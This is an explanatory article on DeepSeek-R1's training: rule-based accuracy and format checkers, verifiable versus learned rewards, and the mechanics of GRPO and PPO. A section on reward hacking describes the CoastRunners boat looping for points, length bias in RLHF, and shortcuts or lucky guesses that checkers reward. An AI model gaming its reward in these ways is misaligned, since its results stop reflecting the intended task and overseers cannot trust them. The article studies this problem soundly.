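# Why DeepSeek-R1 used rule-based rewards, and how verifiable rewards became the standard signal for training reasoning models

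## Background: reinforcement learning for language models and the DeepSeek-R1 models

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released in January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its working at length before answering, and it is strongest at mathematics, programming and other problems where this helps. DeepSeek trained it largely by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model produces answers, the answers are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In earlier chat models, the scores usually came from a second neural network trained to predict human judgements. For reasoning problems, DeepSeek instead used simple programs that compared the final answer with a known solution or ran the model's code against tests. DeepSeek released another model at the same time, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it trained using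 only this kind of reinforcement learning.

### Three stages of training

A simple example helps distinguish the stages of training. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his book on training language models with human feedback, includes the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The answer is 77.

In pre-training, the first stage, engineers run a neural network over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. A token is a word or a piece of one. The result is a base model, which will continue the prime-number question in whatever way similar text tends to continue. It might produce a worked solution, another exam question (since exam questions often come in lists), or a bare number that happens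 to be wrong. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) noted in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions.

Supervised fine-tuning uses examples to narrow the range of responses the model gives. Somebody writes a good response that lists 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, adds them one at a time and finishes with 77. The model is then trained on this demonstration, still by next-token prediction. This works, but the model learns to imitate one particular text. Suppose it would otherwise have paired 3 with 17 and 7 with 13 to get two twenties, then added the remaining 37. That solution is equally good, but fine-tuning still shifts the probabilities towards the written one.

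Reinforcement learning needs no written solution. The language model being trained, called the policy because it chooses outputs, samples several complete answers to the question, called rollouts. Suppose it samples sixteen, and five give the answer 77, while some of the others count 1 as a prime and reach 78, or leave out 2 and reach 75. Each rollout receives a numerical reward, here 1 for an answer of 77 and 0 for anything else. The model's parameters are then updated to make the tokens of the five correct rollouts more probable, and the cycle repeats with new samples.

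The reward does not depend on how a rollout reached 77, so the listing method, the pairing method and a lucky guess all get the same score. The policy can learn from the question only if it already gets it right some of the time. If all sixteen rollouts fail, they all score 0 and the scores give the update no direction. Lambert describes the training as taking behaviours that work only occasionally in the base model and making them robust. He also reports that this kind of training seems to have become viable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards, which is consistent with weaker base models having fewer correct rollouts to reinforce.

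### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A program can compare an answer with 77, but most of what people ask a chatbot can't be checked this way. Lambert's contrasting example is a request to explain opportunity cost in economics, where a score has to reflect clarity, completeness and helpfulness, which a program can't judge by comparing the response with a reference answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns to score responses from human judgments.

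Ouyang and colleagues did this in three steps, with a team of 40 contractors. First, the contractors wrote demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, on about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used those comparisons to train a learned reward model, a neural network that gives an answer to a prompt a single score. Usually, the difference between two answers' scores is passed through an S-shaped curve to give the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer. Training adjusts the network so that its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Finally, the reward model scored the policy's answers to another 31,000 prompts, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) updated the policy to raise the scores.

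Those 31,000 prompts had no human labels. The method's main attraction is that people compare a limited number of answers once, and the reward model can then score as many rollouts as the training needs. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

The reward model only approximates the judgements of the people who compared the answers, and it has learned from a limited range of answers. Its scores become unreliable once the policy produces text unlike anything in those comparisons. RLHF therefore usually includes a KL penalty, based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The training procedure compares the probabilities that the current policy and the starting model give to the policy's tokens, and it deducts more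 from the reward as the gap widens. The policy can still improve its score, but the penalty discourages it from moving away from the kind of text that the reward model can score reliably. Researchers can also update the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues describe a loop in which people compare answers from the current best policy, and the researchers train a new reward model on those comparisons and then a new policy against it.

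An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole answer, while a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. A rollout might wrongly count 1 as a prime, then make an addition error and still reach the correct answer, 77. An outcome reward model trained to predict whether final answers are right should score this rollout highly, but a process reward model should give a low score to the step that lists the primes. A checker, the fixed program that compares the final number with 77, also gives one score per answer, but it isn't trained and always gives the same answer the same score.

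### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is computed, without doing what the designers intended. The problem is older than language models. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. They used the points as the reward and expected the boat to race, but it circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the course, yet it scored higher than human players.

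The reward in that case was the game's own score, a fixed rule with no neural network in it, so rule-based rewards can also be hacked. A learned reward model adds another source of flaws, because any accidental pattern in the human comparisons can end up in its scores. Length is a familiar example. Lambert notes that early RLHF systems tended to produce longer answers, with only marginal gains in how people ranked them.

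### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Supervised fine-tuning usually precedes reinforcement learning, as it did for InstructGPT. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, deliberately skipped it. They hypothesized that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model explores, and that examples written by people cap its performance. They applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, DeepSeek's pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters. The prompt only required the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and then its answer inside another. Checkers rewarded correct answers and the required layout. The model was updated with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each rollout against the others for the same question.

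Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, so the full run of 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million rollouts. This scale matters for the choice of reward because any of these rollouts could have exploited a flaw in the scoring, if there was one.

Guo and colleagues tracked the model's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. The model answered 15.6% of the problems correctly on average at the start of training and 77.9% at the end. Its final score rose to 86.7% when the researchers sampled several answers per problem and took the most common one. These scores were close to the best available in early 2025. In DeepSeek's own comparison, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 79.2% on the same competition.

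The rollouts also grew much longer during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and more of them contained passages in which the model checked earlier steps or tried another approach, although nobody had given it examples of this. Both the reward and the limit on rollout length affected the model's output. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum rollout length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they attribute a substantial jump in both accuracy and length at that point to the change.

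### DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero was good at AIME problems, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It also did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek built R1 to fix these weaknesses, using a four-stage training pipeline.

1. A small round of supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples with a readable, conversational style of reasoning. DeepSeek made these from R1-Zero's own rollouts, keeping those with correct answers and having human annotators and another of its models rewrite them.
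2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, much as for R1-Zero, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, starting afresh from DeepSeek-V3-Base. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning samples, which DeepSeek obtained by sampling several answers per question from the stage-two model and keeping only the correct ones. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and the like.
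4. A second round of reinforcement learning, on a mixture of reasoning problems and general requests.

Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage. The table shows its scores on AIME and AlpacaEval 2.0. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a GPT-4 model compares the tested model's answers to general requests with those of a reference model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins.

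| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| R1, stage 1 | Small fine-tuning set | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, stage 3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, final | Second round of reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 87.6 |

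After all four stages of training, R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME. The longer pipeline mostly improved readability and general usefulness, and the largest gain on AlpacaEval came in the last stage. That stage also introduced learned reward models. Checkers still scored the reasoning problems, but they cannot score a piece of writing, so DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. R1 as a whole was therefore trained partly with learned reward models, and DeepSeek's case for rule-based rewards concerns reasoning tasks.

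### Publication, and the two reasons

DeepSeek posted its R1 paper as a preprint in January 2025. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version on 17 September 2025, and DeepSeek has also revised the preprint to include far more detail on data and training. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the supplementary material put the cost of training R1 at the equivalent of $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model.

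Peer review also addressed a dispute over the source of R1's abilities. Press reports in January had suggested that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that the base model's web data would have included some AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall, a referee from the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure, but that replication attempts elsewhere suggested DeepSeek's training method worked well enough without such copying.

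Guo and colleagues explain their choice of reward only briefly in the *Nature* paper. They write that they used no neural reward models, whether outcome-based or process-based, for reasoning tasks, and they give two reasons. They observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining a reward model takes substantial computing resources and complicates the training pipeline. These reasons are related, since a main reason to retrain a reward model partway through is that the policy has begun to produce outputs the model no longer scores reliably.

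## The accuracy and format checkers used to train R1-Zero

DeepSeek's January preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), described R1-Zero's rewards in two short bullet points. The first covered an accuracy reward, using math problems and LeetCode programming exercises as examples, and the second covered a format reward. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek clarified what kinds of data it had used in response to the referees' comments. The supplement that Guo and colleagues published with the *Nature* paper describes the problems by category.

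### The four kinds of problem

| Data | Prompts | What the model had to output | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | A number, expression or equation | A match with the reference answer |
| Code | 17,000 | A program, or a corrected version of one | Passing the tests |
| Science | 22,000 | One option from a list | A match with the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | An option or a number | An automatic check, usually against a known answer |

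These add up to 80,000 prompts, all in Chinese or English, but the total is uncertain. Guo and colleagues list 17,000 code prompts in their table, while in their text they describe 17,000 competition questions "along with 8k bug fixing problems". They also report that R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions, or 1.6 passes through the data, which implies a dataset of about 208,000 questions, so the table may not match R1-Zero's training data exactly. DeepSeek used another 66,000 general prompts only for R1, with learned reward models scoring the responses for helpfulness and safety.

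The mathematics questions came from exams and competitions, ranging in difficulty from regional contests to international Olympiads. DeepSeek took them only from competitions held before 2023, to keep them separate from the tests it later used for evaluation. The model could reason in any form, but it had to put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box drawn by a typesetting command. A program then compared that answer with the reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

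A character-by-character comparison would reject a correct answer if the reference is x² + 3x − 2 and the model writes 3x − 2 + x². When DeepSeek filtered worked solutions for R1's first fine-tuning set, it used SymPy, an open-source algebra library, to parse and compare expressions. Such a library can subtract one expression from the other and test whether the result is zero.

For a competition programming question, the model got a problem description, limits on input size and a few example inputs with their outputs. It had to write a complete function or program, which the checker ran on hidden test cases. The tests had to be hidden because otherwise a program could pass by printing outputs the model had already seen. They checked speed as well as correctness, so a program that produced the right answer too slowly could still fail.

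The bug-fixing problems came from real bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each problem included the report, the faulty code and a set of unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of behaviour), at least some of which the code failed. The corrected code had to pass every test. Guo and colleagues say they still had very little training data for software engineering, and they expected R1's successor to be better at software engineering.

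Science questions had the simplest rule. Each had four to eight options, and the reward depended only on whether the model picked the correct one. Nearly half the questions were about chemistry, about three in ten were about biology, and the rest covered physics and a few other subjects. A checker for multiple-choice questions can be very simple. For example, DeepSeek's evaluation on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, extracts the letter after the word "ANSWER" and compares it with the correct one.

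The drawback of multiple choice is that guessing often works. A model that picks at random from four options will be right in 4 of 16 rollouts on average, and has a 99% chance of being right at least once. With eight options, that chance is still 88%. On an AIME problem, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The science questions therefore nearly always produced some reward, but more of it would have gone to reasoning unrelated to the answer.

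The logic set combined multiple-choice brain teasers from the web with program-generated problems. DeepSeek made some of the generated problems by converting competitive programming exercises and their test cases into reasoning questions. Others were ciphers, probability questions or puzzles such as the Zebra puzzle, where the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. They also included the 24 game, where the player combines given numbers to make 24. Several combinations may work, so a checker would need to evaluate the model's expression instead of matching it with one stored solution.

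None of these checkers needs a neural network in GPU memory, but they can still be slow, mainly because checking code means running it. DeepSeek ran the checks while it generated new rollouts, so that the GPUs did not sit idle.

### The format reward and the sum

R1-Zero's prompt specified one pair of tags for the reasoning and another for the answer, but contained no advice on how to reason. DeepSeek deliberately left out any instruction to reflect or to use a particular strategy, so that the researchers could observe what the training produced without one. The format reward went to rollouts that enclosed their reasoning in the required tags, which a simple text search can check. This reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning, so nonsense inside the tags would also have earned it.

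DeepSeek added the accuracy reward and the format reward with equal weight:

total reward = accuracy reward + format reward

Suppose the accuracy and format rewards are worth 1 point each. A rollout with the right answer and the right format scores 2, and one with neither scores 0. A wrong answer in the right format scores 1, the same as a right answer in the wrong format.

That tie probably mattered little for most of the run. GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so a point that every rollout receives doesn't change the update. Once the model used the tags every time, only the accuracy reward could differ between rollouts. The format reward could have had more influence earlier in training. If all 16 rollouts gave wrong answers but only some used the tags, the update would still have pushed the model towards using them, but it would have taught the model nothing about the problem.

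### Writing tests for contest problems

A code checker's accuracy depends on its tests, and contest websites do not always publish theirs. DeepSeek gathered 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two programming contest sites. The original test cases were not public, so DeepSeek built replacements in three steps.

1. It prompted DeepSeek-V2.5, one of its earlier language models, to write short Python programs that generate test inputs for each problem.
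2. It used submissions already known to be correct to find invalid cases. If a correct program gives the wrong output on a test case, the fault must lie in the case, so DeepSeek discarded it.
3. It used submissions known to be incorrect to choose among the remaining cases, and kept sets of cases that exposed their flaws.

The example problem in DeepSeek's prompt shows why the third step is useful. The task is to count the substrings (unbroken stretches of a string of letters) that meet two conditions, in a string of up to 100,000 letters. A program that checks every substring separately will work well on ten letters, but on 100,000 letters it has about 5 billion substrings to check and will run out of time. This program would pass if the tests used only short strings. DeepSeek therefore asks in the prompt for large inputs and for awkward ones, such as a single letter repeated throughout or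 two letters alternating.

This method finds the mistakes that earlier contestants made, but a model may make different ones that the tests might not catch. Guo and colleagues describe the method only for the small fine-tuning set at the start of R1's pipeline. They do not explain where the hidden tests for reinforcement learning came from, so DeepSeek may have obtained those another way.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

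All these rules score the model's final answer, so the reasoning before it affects the reward only by leading to a right or wrong answer.

Suppose a model has to reduce 16/64 to its lowest terms. In one rollout, it divides the top and bottom by 16 and gets 1/4. In another, it crosses out the 6 in both numbers and also gets 1/4. The second method is invalid and would, for example, wrongly turn 13/36 into 1/6. But the checker only checks the answer in the box, so both rollouts get the full accuracy reward. If both used the tags, they also get the full format reward, and the update makes both more likely.

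Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the *Nature* paper, objected in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the training rewards every token in a successful rollout, including tangents and dead ends. He thinks researchers who train only on outcomes are deluding themselves if they conclude that the model has learned something about the process.

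He describes the reward correctly, but good and bad methods need not do equally well over a whole run. Crossing out digits gives the wrong answer for nearly all other fractions, and wrong answers earn no accuracy reward. With enough varied questions, methods that usually work should collect more reward than methods that occasionally work. Training therefore selects for reliability on the kinds of question in the training set. This is a weaker property than valid reasoning, because a shortcut that works on most of those questions would also survive.

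DeepSeek also left out proofs because its checker scored only the final answer. Guo and colleagues say it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct. If a problem asks for the sum of the primes below 20, a program can look for 77. If it asks for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, the question already gives the conclusion, so the checker would have to score the steps. A valid proof can also take many forms, so comparing it with a reference proof would not show whether it is correct. Leaving out proofs excluded a large part of advanced mathematics, including many Olympiad problems.

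### Rule-based, verifiable and learned rewards

A reward is rule-based if a fixed program computes it. For reasoning problems, a reward is verifiable if it comes from checking whether an answer is correct against something outside the scorer, such as a reference answer or a set of tests. The score from a learned reward model is usually neither. People often use the two terms interchangeably, which is harmless for R1-Zero's mathematics problems, but the difference matters for other rewards.

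| Reward | Rule-based? | Verifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a reference answer, or running tests | Yes | Yes |
| Format reward | Yes | No, it checks only the layout |
| Language-consistency reward | Yes | No, it checks only the language |
| Language model comparing an answer with a reference | No | Yes, though the comparison can be wrong |
| Reward model trained on compiler results | No | No |
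| Proof assistant | Yes | Yes, including every step |

For R1, DeepSeek introduced a **language-consistency reward**, the proportion of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. If the target is English and 940 of a rollout's 1,000 words are English, the reward is 0.94. DeepSeek added this number to the accuracy reward. Since it can't exceed 1, a wrong answer with reasoning entirely in English could never outscore a right answer with reasoning in mixed languages.

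The language-consistency reward is a rule based on a word count, but it measures something readers prefer rather than correctness, since a solution that switches to Chinese halfway through can still be correct. Guo and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters for about 5,000 steps, with and without the reward. Language consistency declined steadily without the reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left performance on a mathematics benchmark about the same and slightly lowered performance on a coding benchmark, which DeepSeek accepted to make the output readable. The experiment used one small model, so the effect on performance could be different at R1's size.

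The same count of English words would be verifiable if a user asked for a reply entirely in English, because it would directly check whether the model followed the instruction. Whether a reward is verifiable therefore depends on the task as well as on the program that computes the reward.

Some questions have a definite answer that a simple rule cannot match because it can be worded in many ways. If the reference answer is "the Peace of Westphalia", then "the 1648 treaties signed at Münster and Osnabrück" is also correct, but the two share almost no words. For some of R1's later fine-tuning data, DeepSeek gave DeepSeek-V3 the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and asked it to explain its analysis and then label the model's answer correct or incorrect. A language model used this way is called a model-based verifier. As a neural network, it can make mistakes that a fixed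 program would not, but it has a known answer to compare with, whereas a preference model has to judge quality without one.

DeepSeek used these judgements to select examples for supervised fine-tuning but did not include them in R1-Zero's rewards. Guo and colleagues nevertheless name this method, alongside rule-based rewards, as one of two they found robust against reward hacking. They add that it works best for short, well-defined answers, such as a phrase or a single sentence, and does not extend well to long or open-ended writing. DeepSeek's objection to neural reward models therefore applied mainly to those that score an answer without comparing it to a reference.

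**A reward model trained on compiler results.** DeepSeek itself had used this kind of reward seven months before R1. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, had test cases for every programming prompt and could have used pass or fail as the reward. But they worried that some prompts had too few tests to catch every way a program could fail, which would make the reward noisy. They instead used the results to train a reward model to score the policy's programs. On DeepSeek's internal sets of LeetCode problems, the reward model clearly worked better than the raw test results.

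Running the tests shows whether a program passes them. This reward model was trained on data from a verifiable source, but it only estimates whether a program would pass, based on what passing programs looked like in that data. It therefore has the same kind of weakness as any other learned reward model, and can give a high score to a program that would fail every test.

A learned reward model can still be the better training signal. *CodeScaler* (2026) compared learned reward models with pass-or-fail test rewards on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 programming problems. Its own reward model, trained on preference data from verified code problems, did better than the tests, while two existing reward models did not. The paper attributes the gain partly to a denser signal. If two programs both fail, the tests give each of them 0, but a reward model can give a higher score to the one that is nearly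 right. Zhu and colleagues gave a different explanation, incomplete tests, which DeepSeek's later test-writing procedure addresses. Neither result contradicts the distinction in the table, because a reward can be useful for training without verifying that an answer is correct.

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks a proof written in a formal language. It accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, which makes it both rule-based and verifiable. Unlike R1-Zero's checkers, it also checks the reasoning. It would reject a proof that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes, even though the result is right.

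A proof assistant, however, can check a proof only if both the proof and the statement being proved are written in its formal language. Someone must first translate the problem, and if the translation is wrong, the proof assistant may accept a valid proof of a different theorem. R1-Zero wrote its reasoning in ordinary English and Chinese, which a proof assistant cannot check.

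## GRPO and DeepSeek's reward choices before R1

The checkers give each rollout a single score, and GRPO uses those scores to update the policy. DeepSeek introduced the algorithm in February 2024, eleven months before R1, in *DeepSeekMath*, a paper on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. GRPO works the same way whether a checker or a neural network produces the scores, and DeepSeek first used it with neural networks.

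### From rewards to advantages

For each question, the policy samples a group of G rollouts, which receive the rewards r₁ to r_G. GRPO then computes an advantage for each rollout:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Subtracting the mean sets the direction of the update, so tokens become more probable if their rollout scored above the group's average and less probable if it scored below. Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean, puts all questions on a common scale. If accuracy were the only reward, giving 10 points for a right answer would therefore have the same effect as giving 1.

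If R1-Zero's accuracy and format rewards are worth 1 point each, a group of eight rollouts from early in training might have two with the right answer and the tags (2 points each), five with a wrong answer and the tags (1 point each), and one with a wrong answer and no tags (0 points). The rewards add up to 9, so their mean is 1.125. The squared distances from the mean average 0.359, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.60.

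| Rollouts | Reward | Distance from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, with tags | 2 | +0.875 | +1.46 |
| 5 wrong, with tags | 1 | −0.125 | −0.21 |
| 1 wrong, without tags | 0 | −1.125 | −1.88 |

The strongest push on any single rollout here is against the one without tags. The five wrong answers with tags are penalized only slightly because their rewards are close to the average. Once the model uses the tags every time, the group has two rewards of 2 and six of 1. The mean is then 1.25, the standard deviation is 0.43, and the advantages are +1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with tags is now penalized almost three times as heavily as when one rollout lacked them.

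From then on, the advantages depend only on the fraction p of the group that is right. The point for tags cancels out, leaving rewards of 1 and 0, which have a mean of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Putting these into the formula gives:

right answer: +√((1 − p)/p)

wrong answer: −√(p/(1 − p))

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
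| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

GRPO therefore reinforces a right answer most strongly when right answers are rare. This suits hard problems, where the single successful attempt may contain the only useful method. But a lucky guess, or a wrong answer that the checker accepted by mistake, would get the same +2.65.

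In the top and bottom rows, all eight rewards equal the mean, so the policy learns nothing about the question from that group. The standard deviation is also zero, so strictly the formula gives 0 ÷ 0. *AgentMath* (2025) avoids this by adding a small constant to the standard deviation, which makes the advantage zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a later variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

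Uniform groups are common on hard questions. If the policy has a 5% chance of solving a problem, 44% of groups of 16 will contain no right answer. At a 1% chance, 85% will contain none. The policy still has to generate all of those rollouts, which may run to thousands of tokens each.

### The update

GRPO next adjusts the policy's parameters to increase an objective. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the objective for one question is the average over the group of:

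min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β × KL

Here ρᵢ is the rollout's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* has the same form, except that it uses a separate ratio for each token and averages over the tokens in a rollout.

The ratio is needed because DeepSeek made several updates from each batch of samples, since sampling is slow. For R1-Zero, it generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, split them at random into 16 mini-batches of 512, and made one update with each. By the last mini-batch, the policy had changed 15 times since it produced the rollouts.

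The clip function limits how far these repeated updates on the same samples can move the policy. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token in a right answer had a probability of 0.30 when it was sampled. Once its probability reaches 0.36, the ratio is 1.2, and raising the probability further no longer increases the objective. For a token in a wrong answer, lowering the probability no longer increases the objective once the ratio falls to 0.8.

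DeepSeek used a far looser limit in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, with ε set to 10. The lower bound, 1 − ε, was −9, which a ratio of probabilities can never reach. Clipping could therefore affect a token only if it was in an above-average rollout and its probability had grown more than elevenfold. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a lower ε can cut off the update for many tokens and make the model worse, while a higher one may make training unstable.

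The last term is the KL penalty, here measured against a fixed copy of the policy called the reference model. DeepSeek estimates it from the sampled text as:

KL = π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

where π and π_ref are the probabilities under the current policy and the reference model. If both are 0.25, the estimate is zero. If the policy has moved to 0.5 and the reference model is still at 0.25, it is about 0.19. The coefficient β sets how much this matters. DeepSeek used 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* but only 0.001 for R1-Zero, and for R1-Zero it also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

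Guo and colleagues say they made the replacements because the training was long. Over thousands of steps the policy can move far from where it started, and they wanted to balance exploration against stability. The rule-based reward probably made this safer, since a program that checks for 77 in a box works just as well on unfamiliar reasoning, unlike a learned reward model. Some later work drops the penalty altogether, including *AgentMath* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which also scores its rollouts with a rule-based verifier.

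### What GRPO removes from PPO

DeepSeek designed GRPO as a version of PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, that needs fewer computing resources. Both algorithms use a clipped probability ratio, but they differ in how they measure whether a reward is better than expected.

PPO trains a value model, a second neural network that reads a partly written answer and predicts the reward it will eventually get. For the prime-number question, the prediction should fall when the policy lists 1 as a prime, and recover if the policy notices the mistake. PPO usually combines these predictions through a method called generalized advantage estimation. If V(t) is the prediction just before token t, and rₜ is any reward that arrives at that token, then:

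δₜ = rₜ + V(t + 1) − V(t)

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Each δ measures how much the expected reward changed with one token. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly later changes count towards an earlier token's advantage.

PPO can therefore give different advantages to different tokens in the same answer, so it could in principle penalise the token where a solution went wrong. When each answer gets a single score, GRPO gives every token in that answer the same advantage. Kambhampati criticised this feature of R1's training.

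DeepSeek gave up the value model for several reasons. It is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train when the only reward comes at the end of the answer. Guo and colleagues argue that long reasoning makes this harder still, because the policy may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start, so a partial answer is a poor guide to the final reward.

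Guo and colleagues also object to how PPO applies the KL penalty. PPO as used in RLHF subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token, and since training maximises the total reward, a longer answer can accumulate a larger penalty. They suspect that this could stop answers from growing longer, and R1-Zero's reasoning developed through longer answers. GRPO instead adds the penalty to the objective, separately from the reward.

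GRPO and rule-based rewards each reduce the number of models needed during training. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models that RLHF with PPO has to hold in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. GRPO removes the value model and rule-based checkers replace the reward model, which leaves only the policy and the reference model. However, GRPO needs a group of rollouts for every question to estimate the average reward, and DeepSeek sampled 64 per question in *DeepSeekMath*.

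### DeepSeek's comparison with PPO

Guo and colleagues tested the two algorithms on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 2.4 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions of PPO, but came close to GRPO with λ at 1.0.

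The formula suggests that this setting matters so much because it controls how heavily the advantage depends on the value model's predictions. At 0.95, the weight of the final reward shrinks by 5% with each token of distance. For a token 100 places before the end, the final reward has only 0.6% of its full weight, so the advantage depends almost entirely on the value model's predictions over the next few dozen tokens. Poor predictions then produce a poor training signal. At 1.0, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage becomes the final reward minus the prediction at that token. This is very close to what GRPO computes before it divides by the standard deviation, except that PPO estimates the expected reward with a trained network and GRPO uses the group's average.

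The experiment therefore supports GRPO mainly as a way to save computation. Guo and colleagues also say that PPO can perform comparably when well tuned but needs extra computation for the tuning and the value model. They used one fairly small model and one type of problem, so the gap could differ at R1's scale. But if tuned PPO does nearly as well, GRPO is unlikely to be the main reason for R1-Zero's results.

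### GRPO's first rewards came from learned models

GRPO removes PPO's value model but still needs a source of rewards. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, lists reward models among the inputs in its pseudocode. People often treat GRPO and rule-based rewards as one invention because R1 made both famous. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes GRPO as eliminating PPO's dependence on the reward model as well as the value model. Wang and colleagues explain PPO under the heading of RLHF and GRPO under verifiable rewards.

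DeepSeek presented GRPO's group comparison as a good match for learned reward models, which usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. A reward model's scores may have no natural zero point, but this isn't a problem if only the differences within a group matter.

DeepSeek started from a supervised fine-tuned version of the model and used about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K (a set of grade-school word problems) and MATH. It built the initial reward model from its own 7-billion-parameter mathematics base model. It limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, compared with 32,768 at the start of R1-Zero's training. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH.

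DeepSeek also tried process reward models, which score each step of an answer. GRPO standardises these scores across the whole group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the scores for its own step and all later ones. If an answer has three steps with standardised scores of +0.5, −1.0 and +0.2, tokens in the first step get −0.3, tokens in the second get −0.8, and tokens in the third get +0.2. In tests with a smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model, scoring each step worked better than giving one score per answer.

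Another variant retrained the reward model during the run, because DeepSeek was concerned that the old reward model might no longer be able to supervise a policy that had changed. DeepSeek generated new training data from the current policy's answers and continued training the reward model on a mixture that included 10% of the older data. It then made the current policy the new reference model and continued the run. Two rounds of this improved results significantly, with most of the gain in the first round. DeepSeek had therefore found retraining useful a year before R1, where it gave the resources needed for retraining as a reason to avoid learned reward models.

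DeepSeek trained these reward models on labels from a rule that checked whether each answer was right, so it could have used that rule as the reward. It did use the rule directly in online rejection sampling fine-tuning, a simpler method in which the policy generates answers and then trains on the correct ones. GRPO with a learned reward model beat this method, which DeepSeek attributed to GRPO reinforcing or penalising answers by different amounts depending on the reward model's score.

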